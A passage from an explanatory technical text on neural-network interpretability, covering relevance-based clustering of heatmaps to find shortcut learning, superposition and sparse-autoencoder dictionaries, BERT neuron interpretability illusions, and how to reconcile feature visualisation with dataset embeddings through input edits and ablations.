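1. For each image, calculate how much every pixel contributed to the score for a label, using layer-wise relevance propagation. The result is a heatmap.
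2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link each heatmap to those most like it, and use spectral clustering to find groups.
4. Look at the groups that stand out most clearly.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score and works backwards. It divides each unit's share of the score among the units in the layer before, in proportion to what they contributed to its activation:

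Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) Rⱼ

Rⱼ is the share of unit j, and zᵢⱼ is what unit i contributed to j's activation. For the brown cow, the grass unit has a share of 4 and an activation of 8. If a unit for green colour contributed 6 of the 8 and a unit for fine texture contributed 2, they receive shares of 3 and 1. These add up to 4, and when the calculation reaches the pixels, their shares add up to the score.

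Spectral clustering finds the groups from the matrix I − D⁻¹S, where S contains the similarities between heatmaps and the diagonal matrix D contains each heatmap's total similarity to the others. The number of zero eigenvalues equals the number of completely separate groups. For example, four heatmaps in two unconnected pairs give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2, and the jump after the second indicates two groups. Real groups are rarely completely separate, so a researcher looks for a large jump after several small eigenvalues. Lapuschkin and colleagues used t-SNE only to illustrate the groups, so distortions in the t-SNE map could not have created them.

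### The source tag and the aeroplane borders

Lapuschkin and colleagues studied two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC, a collection of labelled photographs. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small patches. Both recognised horses well, but about a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in a corner, and the heatmaps indicated that the Fisher vector classifier was using the tag.

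SpRAy sorted this classifier's heatmaps for horses into four groups. One highlighted the horse and rider, another highlighted hurdles and other riding equipment, and the other two highlighted the tag, one in upright photographs and one in wide ones. When Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse photographs, the classifier's score for "horse" fell considerably, while the neural network's score hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the classifier changed its answer from "car" to "horse".

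The aeroplane case is stronger evidence for the clustering than the tag, which is the best-known result. The tag does not concern a neural network, and the researchers had already found it by looking at individual heatmaps. In the aeroplane case, the neural network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled out the borders of other photographs. For aeroplanes, this border was usually plain blue sky. SpRAy found a group of aeroplane photographs whose heatmaps highlighted the border, which nobody had noticed when inspecting the heatmaps one at a time. Filling the border differently strongly affected the network's output.

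*Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) later adapted the method to larger datasets. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) points out that it can start from any attribution method and that an embedding can replace the clustering. *Skull-stripping induces shortcut learning in MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification* (2025) applied it to brain-scan classifiers.

### What attribution assumes

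A heatmap divides the score into parts that add up to the total, which works less well when features have an effect only in combination. Suppose a classifier gives "horse" 6 points if it detects both a horse's head and a saddle, and none if it detects only one. When both are present, removing either would lower the score by 6. But the two attributions must add up to 6, so they cannot both equal the effect of removal.

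A heatmap also locates the evidence without identifying it. If a classifier uses an animal's colour in one photograph and its shape in another, the heatmaps may highlight the same pixels. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) recommend clustering attributions from a deeper layer instead, because different channels there are more likely to represent the two features. Pixel heatmaps can also separate inputs that the classifier treats alike, as with the tags in upright and wide photographs.

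More fundamentally, the attributions have to be right. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested this with models they had trained to rely on planted artefacts. The explanations were ineffective at revealing artefacts the user did not already know about, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attribution methods also sometimes indicated that a model relied on an artefact when it did not. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches a more favourable conclusion about some explanation methods and proposes a way to compare them on this task.

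*Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025) cites work showing that explanations from methods that pass relevance backwards become less specific to the task under certain conditions. Heatmaps for different labels would then look more alike than they should, so a group of similar heatmaps still needs a test like cutting out the tag or changing the border.

### When the group is small or the feature complicated

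Delzer and Bender tested whether SpRAy could find the groups that other methods need to correct a biased classifier. These methods require labels showing which training images contain the misleading feature, and Delzer and Bender know of no broadly suitable alternative to SpRAy except labelling the images by hand.

One demonstration used images of digits in which half the 0s were coloured red and all the other images were left white. The attributions for 0 formed two clear groups, one for images that the network recognised by colour and one for those it recognised by shape.

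The main experiments were much harder. Four of the five datasets had only 800 training images, and the misleading feature almost always occurred with the same label. In one version, 98% of smiling faces had a bold watermark and 98% of the others had a faint one, which left only eight exceptions in each group. Delzer and Bender report that SpRAy struggled with such severe imbalance and with complex features. When the misleading feature was a person's gender in a classifier for blond hair, the attributions did not separate cleanly, because gender shows in many simpler features, such as beards, make-up and chin shape.

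## Are neurons the right things to visualise?

A network can spread one feature over many units, in which case the input that most activates any single unit will not show that feature. Feature visualisation also works for any weighted combination of units, called a direction in activation space. Researchers disagree about whether single units deserve more attention than other directions.

### Why a network's own axes might be special

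Rotating a layer's axes leaves every distance between inputs the same, so a dataset embedding gives no reason to prefer individual neurons over other directions in the layer. The best reason to prefer them is that many image classifiers apply ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each neuron separately.

Suppose two units receive the values 3 and −2. ReLU turns (3, −2) into (3, 0). If we first rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the values are (0.71, −3.54), and ReLU turns them into (0.71, 0). Rotating back gives (0.5, 0.5), which the next layer would receive instead of (3, 0). Because the result depends on the axes, training may favour features that line up with them. If stripes and red have a unit each, for example, ReLU can cut off a negative value for stripes without affecting red.

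Some units match single concepts. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* reports units for high-level visual concepts that nobody had labelled in the training data, in both classifiers and image generators. But ReLU does not guarantee one concept per unit. The unit Olah and colleagues found that responds to cats, foxes and cars is also in a ReLU network.

### Units against random directions

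In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared the images that most excite a unit with the images that score highest on a random weighted combination of units. The images within each set seemed to have something recognisable in common, and the researchers found no distinction between units and random combinations. They therefore suggested that the space of activations as a whole matters, rather than the individual units.

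A random direction might look meaningful if inputs form tight groups in activation space. The members of a group get similar scores on any direction, so whichever group lies furthest along it will supply most of the top examples. In the invented cow classifier, the two pasture cows score 8.2 and 8.0 on the arbitrary combination 0.5 × unit 1 + 0.7 × unit 2 − 0.5 × unit 3, and the next photograph scores only 4.5. Someone who saw the top two might say that this direction detects cows in pastures, though nothing in the network computes that combination.

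*Network Dissection* (2017) investigated this question with a measure that depends less on a researcher's impression of a few pictures. The measure compares the part of an image where a unit is strongly active with the part that people have marked as, say, grass. The match is the area in both parts divided by the area in at least one. If the unit is strongly active over 40 pixels, the grass covers 60, and 25 pixels are in both, the match is 25/75, or 0.33.

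The researchers then applied random rotations to a layer of AlexNet and counted how many concepts still had a matching unit. If most directions were equally interpretable, rotating the layer should not lower the count. A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), reports that single units matched most concepts better than combinations of units did. It counts 57 of 96 units as interpretable in the first of five layers and 194 of 256 in the last.

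This is better evidence than Szegedy and colleagues had, and it fits Olah and colleagues' finding that random directions were often readable, but less often than units. However, the measure only covers concepts that someone has labelled, so it would miss a direction that responds to something without a name. Random directions are also a weak baseline, because units could easily score higher than them and still score lower than directions chosen to fit the network's activations.

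### More features than units

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) gives several reasons to think that networks represent features as directions. The best-known reason comes from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen", as if royalty and gender each had their own direction.

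A layer may have more of these directions than it has units. Researchers call this superposition, which *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) defines as encoding more features than there are orthogonal basis vectors (directions at right angles to one another). A layer with two units has room for only two orthogonal directions, but it can still store three features if they rarely occur together.

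Suppose the layer can have negative activations and represents fur, wheels and leaves as directions 120 degrees apart. A later layer scores each feature by taking the dot product of the activations with that feature's direction and applying ReLU. The fur score, for instance, is ReLU(0.5 × unit 1 + 0.87 × unit 2).

| Image contains | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Fur score | Wheel score | Leaf score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
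| Fur | 0.5 | 0.87 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | 0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Leaves | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the later layer recovers it exactly, because the other two features each score −0.5 and ReLU sets those scores to zero. When two features are present, their scores are too low, and when all three are present, they cancel out. If each feature appears independently in one image in 100, an image with fur has only about a 2% chance of also containing wheels or leaves, so storing the extra feature would seldom cause these errors.

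In this layer, a dataset embedding of images with one feature each would show three groups, each 1.73 from the other two. Feature visualisation would produce a mix of fur and wheels for unit 1 and fur for unit 2, but leaves for neither. A researcher could find the leaves by visualising the direction (−1, 0), which here means finding the image that suppresses unit 1 most. But in a layer with hundreds of units, many features may not lie along any axis.

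Directions may not be the right things to study either. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* reports that multiplying a layer's activations by a constant changes what later layers represent, even though the direction stays the same. This conflicts with the usual view that an activation vector's direction carries the meaning and its length shows how strongly the feature is present. For example, if the next layer computes ReLU(unit 1 − 2) and ReLU(unit 2), then (3, 3) becomes (1, 3), but (6, 6) becomes (4, 6), which points in another direction. So a picture of a direction may fit strong activations better than weak ones, or the reverse.

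### Finding directions in a dataset

If features need not correspond to units, researchers need another way to choose which directions to visualise. Dey and colleagues (2020) used a dataset to find them. They sampled a million activation vectors from InceptionV1, as is done for an activation atlas, and used PCA or independent component analysis (ICA) to describe the vectors with a few components. For each of 32 evenly spaced points along a component, they synthesised an image to match the activation vector there, then looked at how the images changed along the component.

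For the five photographs given to the cow classifier, the first PCA component contrasts grass with sand. A point near the low end has activations of about (0.7, 3.4, 6.9), and one near the high end has about (8.2, 3.4, 0.4). The images should change from sand to grass, with the same trace of a muzzle throughout.

Dey and colleagues suggest that PCA may have missed the angle of the edges in their artificial filter bank because its components must be at right angles to each other. They also looked for seven properties in each of the first two layers of InceptionV1: the spacing, angle and light-dark order of edges, and four colour contrasts. With 16 components, ICA found all seven in both layers. PCA missed the spacing and the green-red contrast in the first layer, and only that contrast in the second.

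This success depended on earlier work on single neurons. Dey and colleagues based the seven properties on a study by Olah and colleagues, which had sorted the neurons in these layers by hand. Deeper layers had no similarly clear list, so the researchers found it harder to tell whether a component was right. They also needed about two minutes to interpret each component.

Dey (2021), in *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization*, extended the work to every layer of AlexNet and used a simpler way to show each point, finding real image patches with nearby activation vectors instead of synthesising an image. This work became Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025), *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, which replaced the 2020 paper under a new title and compares PCA components with neurons in three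 ways.

One measure is the share of the variance that a given number of directions explains. In AlexNet's first fully connected layer, explaining 80% of the variance takes 42 principal components but 2,782 neurons. PCA was certain to win this comparison, because no other set of orthogonal directions can explain more variance with the same number. Still, the size of the gap shows that the neurons' responses overlap a great deal. But Lampinen and colleagues showed experimentally that a network can rely just as much on a feature that explains little variance.

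Dey and colleagues also ablated directions cumulatively, starting with those of highest variance, and measured AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. In most layers, removing components reduced accuracy more than removing the same number of neurons. This is evidence about what the network uses, but the comparison favours PCA again, because 42 components contain far more of the variance than 42 neurons do. A fairer test would compare removing components with removing neurons when both remove the same amount of variance.

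For the third comparison, 22 people saw two versions of the row of images for a component or neuron, one in the correct order and one shuffled. They had to choose the one with a coherent transition. On average, they did better with components than with neurons in every layer, especially in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected ones. The task tests whether people can see a gradual change, but not whether they can say what is changing or whether the change affects the network's label.

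Dey and colleagues conclude that explanation methods for networks like AlexNet should avoid using neurons as a basis. That seems too strong for the evidence, since PCA had an advantage in two of the three comparisons. PCA also cannot handle superposition. It returns at most as many components as there are units, so if two units represent fur, wheels and leaves, it cannot give each its own direction. If the three are equally common and never occur together, the variance is the same in every direction, and the choice of components is arbitrary.

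### Learning a dictionary of directions

A sparse autoencoder can learn more directions than the layer has units. It is a small separate model that a researcher trains on the layer's activations while the original network stays fixed:

1. Record the layer's activation vector a for a large number of inputs.
2. Convert each vector into a list of k numbers, z = ReLU(Wa + b), where k is usually larger than the number of units.
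3. Rebuild the vector as â = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_kd_k, where each d is a direction of length 1. Together these directions are the dictionary.
4. Calculate the loss, L = ‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k), and average it over the inputs.
5. Adjust W, b and the directions a little to lower the loss, and repeat.

The first term of the loss penalises errors in the rebuilt vector. The second term penalises using many directions at once, and the researcher chooses its weight, λ. If the directions were not fixed at length 1, the model could avoid this penalty by making them longer and the numbers in z smaller.

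The image with fur has the activation vector (0.5, 0.87). With a dictionary of the three feature directions, its code is z = (1, 0, 0) and the penalty is λ. With a dictionary of the units' own axes, its code is (0.5, 0.87) and the penalty is 1.37λ. The penalty therefore favours the feature directions, provided most images contain few of the features.

After training, a researcher can treat each direction like a unit. Its top examples are the inputs with the highest value of z for that direction, and feature visualisation can synthesise an image for it. To ablate the direction, the researcher subtracts its contribution, z × d, from the activation vector. UMAP can also place the directions on a map, with similar ones close together and a synthesised image at each point. This map resembles the maps of units that Rauber and colleagues made, but each point should ideally represent a single feature.

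A less drastic approach keeps the unit but separates its functions. *PURE* (2024) looks for the part of the network that produces each kind of response in a unit, and treats each part's contribution as a purer version of that unit. It reports that this separates the functions of polysemantic units in ResNet models better than activation-based methods do, when CLIP is used to evaluate the visualisations. This can help separate fur from wheels in unit 1, but it can't help with the leaves, which excite neither unit.

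### What people recognise

Much of the support for learned directions has come from researchers' own judgement. In *Towards monosemanticity* (2023), for example, Bricken and colleagues compared neurons with sparse autoencoder directions in a language model, and one author rated 162 of them. For *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (2024, revised 2026), Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues instead recruited 481 people to compare neurons and learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16.

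They learned the directions with non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates the table of activations as A ≈ ZDᵀ, where Z and D have no negative entries. For each of 80 units in a model, they took the 300 images that activated the unit most, learned ten directions from the whole layer's activations on those images, and kept the direction that was most often the strongest.

The first experiment used the task that Borowski and colleagues had devised, with nine strongly exciting photographs and nine contrasting ones for each unit or direction. Because people can sometimes solve this task by elimination, the researchers changed it for the other two experiments, choosing contrasting images from the same or related ImageNet categories wherever they could:

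| Experiment | Correct with neurons | Correct with learned directions |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, original task | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50, related categories | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16, related categories | 77.1% | 81.5% |

The advantage of learned directions was statistically significant in all three experiments, and it grew in deeper layers. Making the task harder to solve by elimination widened the gap for ResNet50, so elimination probably didn't cause the gap. But even with neurons, people did far better than the 50% expected from guessing, so many neurons must respond to something recognisable.

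The choice between neurons and directions also affected which model seemed easier to interpret. With neurons, the two models had no significant difference. With learned directions, ResNet50 did better. Colin and colleagues attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50, and they measured how closely the directions in each model line up with single neurons. Their score for a direction d in a layer of p units is

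(√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

where ‖d‖₁ is the sum of its entries and ‖d‖₂ is its length. The score is 1 for a direction along one unit's axis and 0 for one spread evenly over all the units. It averaged 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.45 for VGG16. In a layer of 256 units, a direction spread evenly over 100 of them would score 0.40, and one spread over about 86 would score 0.45. By this measure, both models are a long way from one feature per neuron.

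Colin and colleagues checked whether the directions matter to the output, using the same kind of attribution as in an activation atlas. The directions mattered about as much as the neurons in ResNet50 and slightly more in VGG16. This makes it unlikely that people were recognising patterns the network ignores, though nobody ablated the directions to confirm it.

The experiment has other limits. The researchers learned a new dictionary around each neuron and chose one of ten directions from it, so the results may not apply to a dictionary learned from a whole layer. All the images were real photographs, so the study supports looking at a direction's top examples instead of a neuron's, but it doesn't show that synthesised images would have the same advantage. Dictionaries also don't make every model readable, since people's scores on sparse autoencoder directions varied considerably across the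 six vision models in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*.

### What depends on the choice of dictionary

Colin and colleagues chose NMF over sparse autoencoders for two reasons. After ReLU, a layer has no negative activations, but a sparse autoencoder can learn a direction with negative entries, which the layer could never produce on its own. They also consider NMF more stable, because a sparse autoencoder's results are sensitive to its training settings. They cite *Archetypal SAE* (2025), in which Fel, Lubana and colleagues propose a more stable sparse autoencoder for large vision models.

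But NMF was one of the algorithms that recovered none of the three properties in Dey and colleagues' artificial filter bank. The studies differ too much to show which algorithm is better, since Dey and colleagues used NMF to find properties that vary smoothly across filters, while the other study used it to separate patterns within a neuron's top examples. An algorithm that works well for one purpose can evidently fail at another, and most real layers have no list of true features to check the results against.

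A sparse autoencoder's features can depend on its random starting values even when the training data stay the same. Suppose the dictionary for fur, wheels and leaves has room for only two directions, and λ is 0.1. The loss is then lowest when the dictionary represents two of the features and omits the third. Because the three are arranged symmetrically, the loss is the same whichever is omitted, so the starting values determine which one is left out. One researcher might find fur and wheels, and another might find wheels and leaves, in the same network.

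A larger dictionary would solve this problem but can introduce another. The image with both fur and wheels has the activation vector (1, 0), and representing it with the separate directions for fur and wheels incurs a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with room for a fourth direction can learn (1, 0) itself, which reduces the penalty to λ. Someone who visualised this direction might report that the network has a feature for dogs in cars, but the network hasn't changed, and its later layer still computes only the three original scores.

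Sparse autoencoders also leave part of the activations unexplained. Even with the right direction for fur, the value of z that minimises (1 − z)² + λz is 1 − λ/2, not 1. If λ is 0.1, z is 0.95 and 0.25% of the squared length is missing. If λ is 0.5, z is 0.75 and 6.25% is missing. Some versions avoid this shrinkage by limiting how many directions may be active instead of penalising their size. Lampinen and colleagues warn that a dictionary of limited size may still leave out features that explain little variance. The output may depend on those features.

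These choices also affect the map if a researcher arranges inputs by their values of z instead of their activations. The distances from the image with fur and wheels then depend on which dictionary the researcher uses:

| What the map compares | Distance to the image with fur | Distance to the image with leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Activations | 1 | 2 |
| Values of z, three directions | 1 | 1.73 |
| Values of z, four directions | 1.41 | 1.41 |

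With three directions, the image is closer to fur than to leaves, as it is in activation space. With four, it is equally far from both, because the dictionary has a separate direction for the combination. In each case, the map would agree with the visualisations of the directions, since both come from the same dictionary. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the dictionary contains the features the network uses.

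Mapping the original activations avoids this circularity, but the map can then separate inputs that have the same values of z and differ only in what the dictionary left out. The map would show two groups, but the visualisations would not show how they differ.

Superposition can cause a disagreement in which a group on the map, such as the images with leaves, has no unit that prefers it. Using learned directions instead of units can remove this disagreement. Other disagreements then depend on the choice of dictionary. If a group still has no matching direction, the algorithm may have distorted the map, the dictionary may be too small, or training with another random seed might have found the direction. A researcher can train several dictionaries of different sizes and put the most trust in directions that recur, but would still have to ablate those directions to find out whether the network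 relies on them.

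## What to conclude when the two disagree

Replacing units with learned directions removes some disagreements between feature visualisation and dataset embedding. For the rest, a researcher has to work out whether one method is wrong or the two describe different things. In a study of the language model BERT, the top examples for a single neuron suggested conflicting interpretations, and the researchers used an embedding to explain why.

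### Neuron 221 in BERT

BERT's last layer represents a sentence as 768 numbers, one for each neuron. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked for the sentences that activated neuron 221 most strongly. Among questions from Quora, these were about the meaning of songs, so the neuron seemed to respond to song titles. Among Wikipedia passages, it responded most strongly to historical events with dates. Among passages from novels, its top examples described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

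To find out whether neuron 221 was unusual, Bolukbasi and colleagues judged sets of ten sentences from four collections, which contained 624,712 sentences altogether. Two people looked for a pattern in each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether the sentences were top examples or a random selection.

| Set of ten sentences | Number of sets | Both people found a pattern | Only one person did |
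|---|---|---|---|
| Top examples of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top examples of a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Most of the patterns in the top examples were therefore not imaginary. But neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections, so a pattern from one collection was a poor guide to what the neuron responds to in general. Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a clear pattern is also not evidence that that particular neuron represents a concept in BERT. The samples were small, with only five to eight sets of neuron examples from each collection.

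In a UMAP map of the sentences, each collection occupied its own region, which explained the conflict. UMAP can exaggerate such gaps, but a simple classifier given the full activation vectors could also distinguish the collections with high accuracy.

Separate regions lead to contradictory top examples, as in this invented case of a layer with two units. In one collection, questions about songs have activations of about (8, 1) and questions about cooking about (3, 2). In the other, sentences about battles are at (7, −9) and sentences about rivers at (2, −8). Unit 1's top examples are songs in the first collection and battles in the second. The songs are 10 away from the battles but only 5.1 away from the cooking questions, so the network represents the two sets of top examples very differently.

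Part of the conflict may have a simpler cause, which is that some collections excite a neuron more strongly than others. Bolukbasi and colleagues compared the activations of each neuron's top ten sentences between pairs of collections. In 62% of cases the ranges did not overlap, so all ten sentences from one collection excited the neuron more than any sentence in the other. Someone who pooled those two collections and looked at the top ten sentences would see only one of the patterns.

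### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways a network might represent a concept such as mathematics. If the concept is global, there is a direction in activation space along which sentences about mathematics become more common from any starting point. If it is dataset-level, this holds only in the region that one dataset occupies. If it is local, sentences about mathematics cluster together, but no direction leads to more and more of them.

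Local concepts can make a neuron's top examples misleading for the same reason that tight groups of inputs can make a random direction look meaningful.

To look for global concepts, the researchers took 915 words and punctuation marks common in all four collections. They divided the sentences into five equal bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less frequent from band to band. By chance, this would happen for 1.7% of neuron-word pairs. It happened for 23 to 30% of pairs within a single collection, but only about 1.6% showed the same trend in all four. That is still far above chance, because random orderings would almost never produce the same trend four times. BERT therefore seems to have some global directions, but most trends found in one collection do not hold in all four.

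The evidence for local concepts is less direct. When people found a pattern in a neuron's top sentences, those sentences tended to be about as close to one another as to their nearest neighbours in activation space. The measure of this overlap averaged 0.026 for neurons and directions with a pattern and 0.010 for those without. The difference is statistically significant, but both values are low on a scale that runs to 1, so it is hard to tell how much of the effect local concepts explain. Some patterns also came from the people judging them. One person found patterns for 56% of the directions they judged, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per direction.

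### A preferred input that matches no group

Bolukbasi and colleagues used real sentences, whereas Baeumel, Vijayakumar and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization*, synthesised inputs for 924 of BERT's neurons. BERT represents each word it receives as a list of numbers, and their search for inputs could produce lists that correspond to no word.

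The synthesised inputs raised the neurons' activations to 42.5 on average, compared with 1.3 for the word that activated each neuron most. On a PCA plot, the synthesised inputs lay apart from the words. They were also far from the words in the full vectors, where the average cosine similarity between a synthesised input and its nearest word was 0.124. For comparison, "sofa" and "couch" have a similarity of 0.67, and "sofa" and "unit" have 0.15.

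Baeumel and colleagues conclude that words produce only about 3% of a neuron's potential activation, so explanations based on words alone may not be faithful. If no word excites a neuron even a tenth as much as the synthesised input does, one could instead conclude that the synthesised input may have little to do with how BERT processes language. They tested one word at a time, however, and the same words might excite the neurons more within a sentence.

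A clear visualisation can also be correct and still lack a matching group on the map. The feature might be rare in the sampled data, or might change the activation vectors too little for the map to show it. To distinguish these cases, a researcher can pass the synthesised input through the network and measure its distance from the nearest real inputs in activation space. If it is about as close to them as real inputs usually are to one another, the group probably exists and the map has scattered it.

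A synthesised image may lie far from all the real inputs in the embedding, as the check by Geirhos and colleagues would suggest for many such images. The researcher can then collect new real inputs that contain the visible pattern and measure the unit's response. A strong response means that the original dataset had too few such inputs, while a weak one means that the synthesised image activates the unit through details that real inputs lack.

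### A group that no unit explains

Suppose a map shows a tight group of photographs taken at night, but no unit's visualisation relates to darkness. The group may be an artefact of the map, which the researcher can check by measuring how well the group separates from the other photographs in the full activation vectors. If it does, many units may each respond slightly differently to night photographs. The researcher can then subtract the average activation vector of the other photographs from that of the group, and visualise the resulting direction.

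Experiments on BERT provide some evidence that studying neurons together can explain what studying them separately does not. When Baeumel and colleagues synthesised one input to excite 250 to 450 neurons that responded strongly to the same word, the result seemed close in meaning to real words. *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (2025) is more systematic. It factorises a language model's activations to find groups of neurons that are active together, then tests each group by changing its activity and observing the effect on the output.

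People may also be looking for the wrong feature. Delzer and Bender wanted spectral relevance analysis, which groups images by attribution, to separate tissue images with different colour casts. The groups followed an unrelated artefact instead. Searching the units only for a response to colour would not have explained these groups.

Delzer and Bender also found that clustering algorithms almost never divided their embeddings into usable groups, perhaps because the groups differed so much in size. Drawing the boundaries by hand worked much better, but a person's expectations can influence where they draw them, which is another reason to label the inputs independently of the map.

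### A unit whose meaning changes between groups

Neuron 221 might have several functions, or it might respond to something that songs, dates and business cards share. It might also represent nothing that people can name. We cannot distinguish these possibilities from the top examples alone.

A common approach is to describe each of a unit's functions separately. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) takes the image patches that most excite a unit, groups them by similarity, and uses CLIP to find words for each group. This helps with a unit that responds to both burritos and dogs. Applying the same idea to neuron 221 would probably yield a neat list of three functions, but the list might only reflect the choice of collections.

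Repeating the analysis on random samples of the same data does not solve this. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recomputes the labels for units in a ResNet-50 on 100 resamples of the images, and reports that one labelling method is more stable than another. Resampling can expose labels that depend on a few unusual images. But resampling the Quora questions would yield only Quora questions, so the song-title label could be stable across all the resamples and still fail on Wikipedia.

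A better test mixes the properties of the groups. A researcher could write Quora-style questions about historical events with dates, and Wikipedia-style passages about the meaning of songs. If the neuron responds to both subjects in both styles, it probably has two functions. If it responds to each subject only in its original style, the concepts are dataset-level.

### Agreement that an intervention contradicts

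Sometimes feature visualisation and dataset embedding both show a feature prominently, but removing it has no effect on the output. The simplest explanation is that the network represents the feature without using it, as the invented cow classifiers do with sand. Another is that both methods are wrong for the same reason, for example because every meadow in the dataset has a fence.

The intervention may also be at fault. Comparing an edit to the input with an ablation of the unit can help to identify the reason:

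| | Ablating the unit changes the output | Ablating the unit does not |
|---|---|---|
| Editing the feature out of the input changes the output | The network relies on the feature, probably through this unit | The network relies on the feature, but other units can carry it |
| Editing the feature out does not | The unit carries something else, or the ablation disrupted later layers | The network probably does not rely on the feature for these inputs |

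### An invented case, tested in order

A classifier for vehicles is good at recognising snowploughs. The synthesised image for unit 7 in one of its later layers shows yellow and black diagonal stripes, but the photographs that activate the unit most sit among pictures of snowy roads on the embedding map. The image suggests that the classifier uses the markings on the vehicle, while the photographs' position on the map suggests that it uses the snow.

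The researcher starts by locating the synthesised image among the photographs. In activation space, a typical photograph is 10 away from its nearest neighbour. The synthesised image is 13 away from a photograph of a striped barrier and 31 away from the nearest photograph in the snowy group. It is only slightly more isolated than a typical photograph, but it does not resemble the snowy group.

Next, the researcher samples photographs from the unit's full range:

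| Response of unit 7 | Photographs with stripes | Photographs with snow |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 96% | 88% |
| 90th to 99th percentile | 71% | 24% |
| 50th to 90th percentile | 9% | 12% |
| Lower half | 2% | 11% |

Snow is common only among the strongest responses, whereas stripes are also common in the next band down. This would make sense if the unit responds to stripes and the boldest stripes in the dataset are on snowploughs. In a second dataset, of road maintenance in summer, the unit's top examples are striped lorries and barriers with no snow. This confirms that the unit responds to stripes, but does not show what the classifier uses to recognise snowploughs.

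To find out, the researcher edits 200 photographs of snowploughs, and repaints the driver's door in one version to check that editing alone does not affect the result:

| Edit | Average response of unit 7 | Average snowplough score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Stripes painted plain yellow | 1.5 | 9.0 |
| Snow replaced by wet tarmac | 8.8 | 7.5 |
| Driver's door repainted | 9.0 | 11.9 |

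The classifier relies on both stripes and snow, but snow affects the label more. The visualisation correctly showed that unit 7 responds most to stripes, while the map pointed to snow. They differed because the visualisation shows what most activates one unit, whereas a group on the map shows which images the network represents similarly.

Finally, the researcher ablates unit 7 by setting it to 1.5, its average when the stripes are missing. The score falls by only 0.5, to 11.5, although painting over the stripes lowered it by 3. Unit 31 also responds less when the stripes are painted over. When the researcher sets both units to the values they had in the repainted photographs, the score falls to 9.2, so the two units together account for nearly all of the 3-point drop.

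Making the edit first showed how large an effect the ablations had to account for. A researcher who began by ablating unit 7 would probably have wrongly concluded that stripes hardly matter.

### Choosing which method to trust

When the two methods disagree, there is some reason to trust the one closer to real data, but real data do not guarantee a correct interpretation. In Borowski and colleagues' experiments, photographs helped people predict a unit's response better than synthesised images did. However, the contradictory patterns for neuron 221 all came from real sentences.

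Real data also can't show how a network responds to features they lack. Casper, Li and colleagues argue in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023) that such features cause many failures after deployment. There is therefore good reason to prefer real data when investigating a classifier's everyday mistakes, but less reason to do so when searching for unknown weaknesses.

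Another rule, which favours neither method in advance, is to trust whichever better predicts the unit's response to new inputs. A researcher writes down what the visualisation and the group each imply about that response, then tests these predictions on inputs that neither method used.

The choice of new inputs matters because the idea that neuron 221 responds to song titles might predict its response to more Quora questions very well but fail on Wikipedia. Accurate predictions also do not show what the network relies on. If snow and stripes always occurred together, they would predict the snowplough score equally well.

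The strictest rule is to trust only interventions. This rule is best justified when the disagreement is about reliance, because reliance is defined in terms of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues give homomorphic encryption as an extreme example of why patterns of activity are not enough. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the computer's internal activity need not resemble the quantities that determine the result.

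Lampinen and colleagues require two things before concluding that a pattern of activity represents some information. Researchers must be able to decode the information consistently from the activity, and changing the activity must change the system's behaviour in the expected way. Feature visualisation and dataset embedding can help with the first condition, and they also suggest which activity to change when testing the second.

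### When an ablation misleads

An ablation can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Suppose a network computes

score = unit 3 − ReLU(unit 2 − unit 1)

and units 1 and 2 have equal activations for every real photograph. The second term is then always zero, and the score depends only on unit 3. If the three activations are 8, 8 and 10, the score is 10. Setting unit 1 to zero lowers it to 2, which makes the unit look very important. But no photograph can change the score by changing units 1 and 2 together. Replacing both with their values from another photograph would leave the score at 10.

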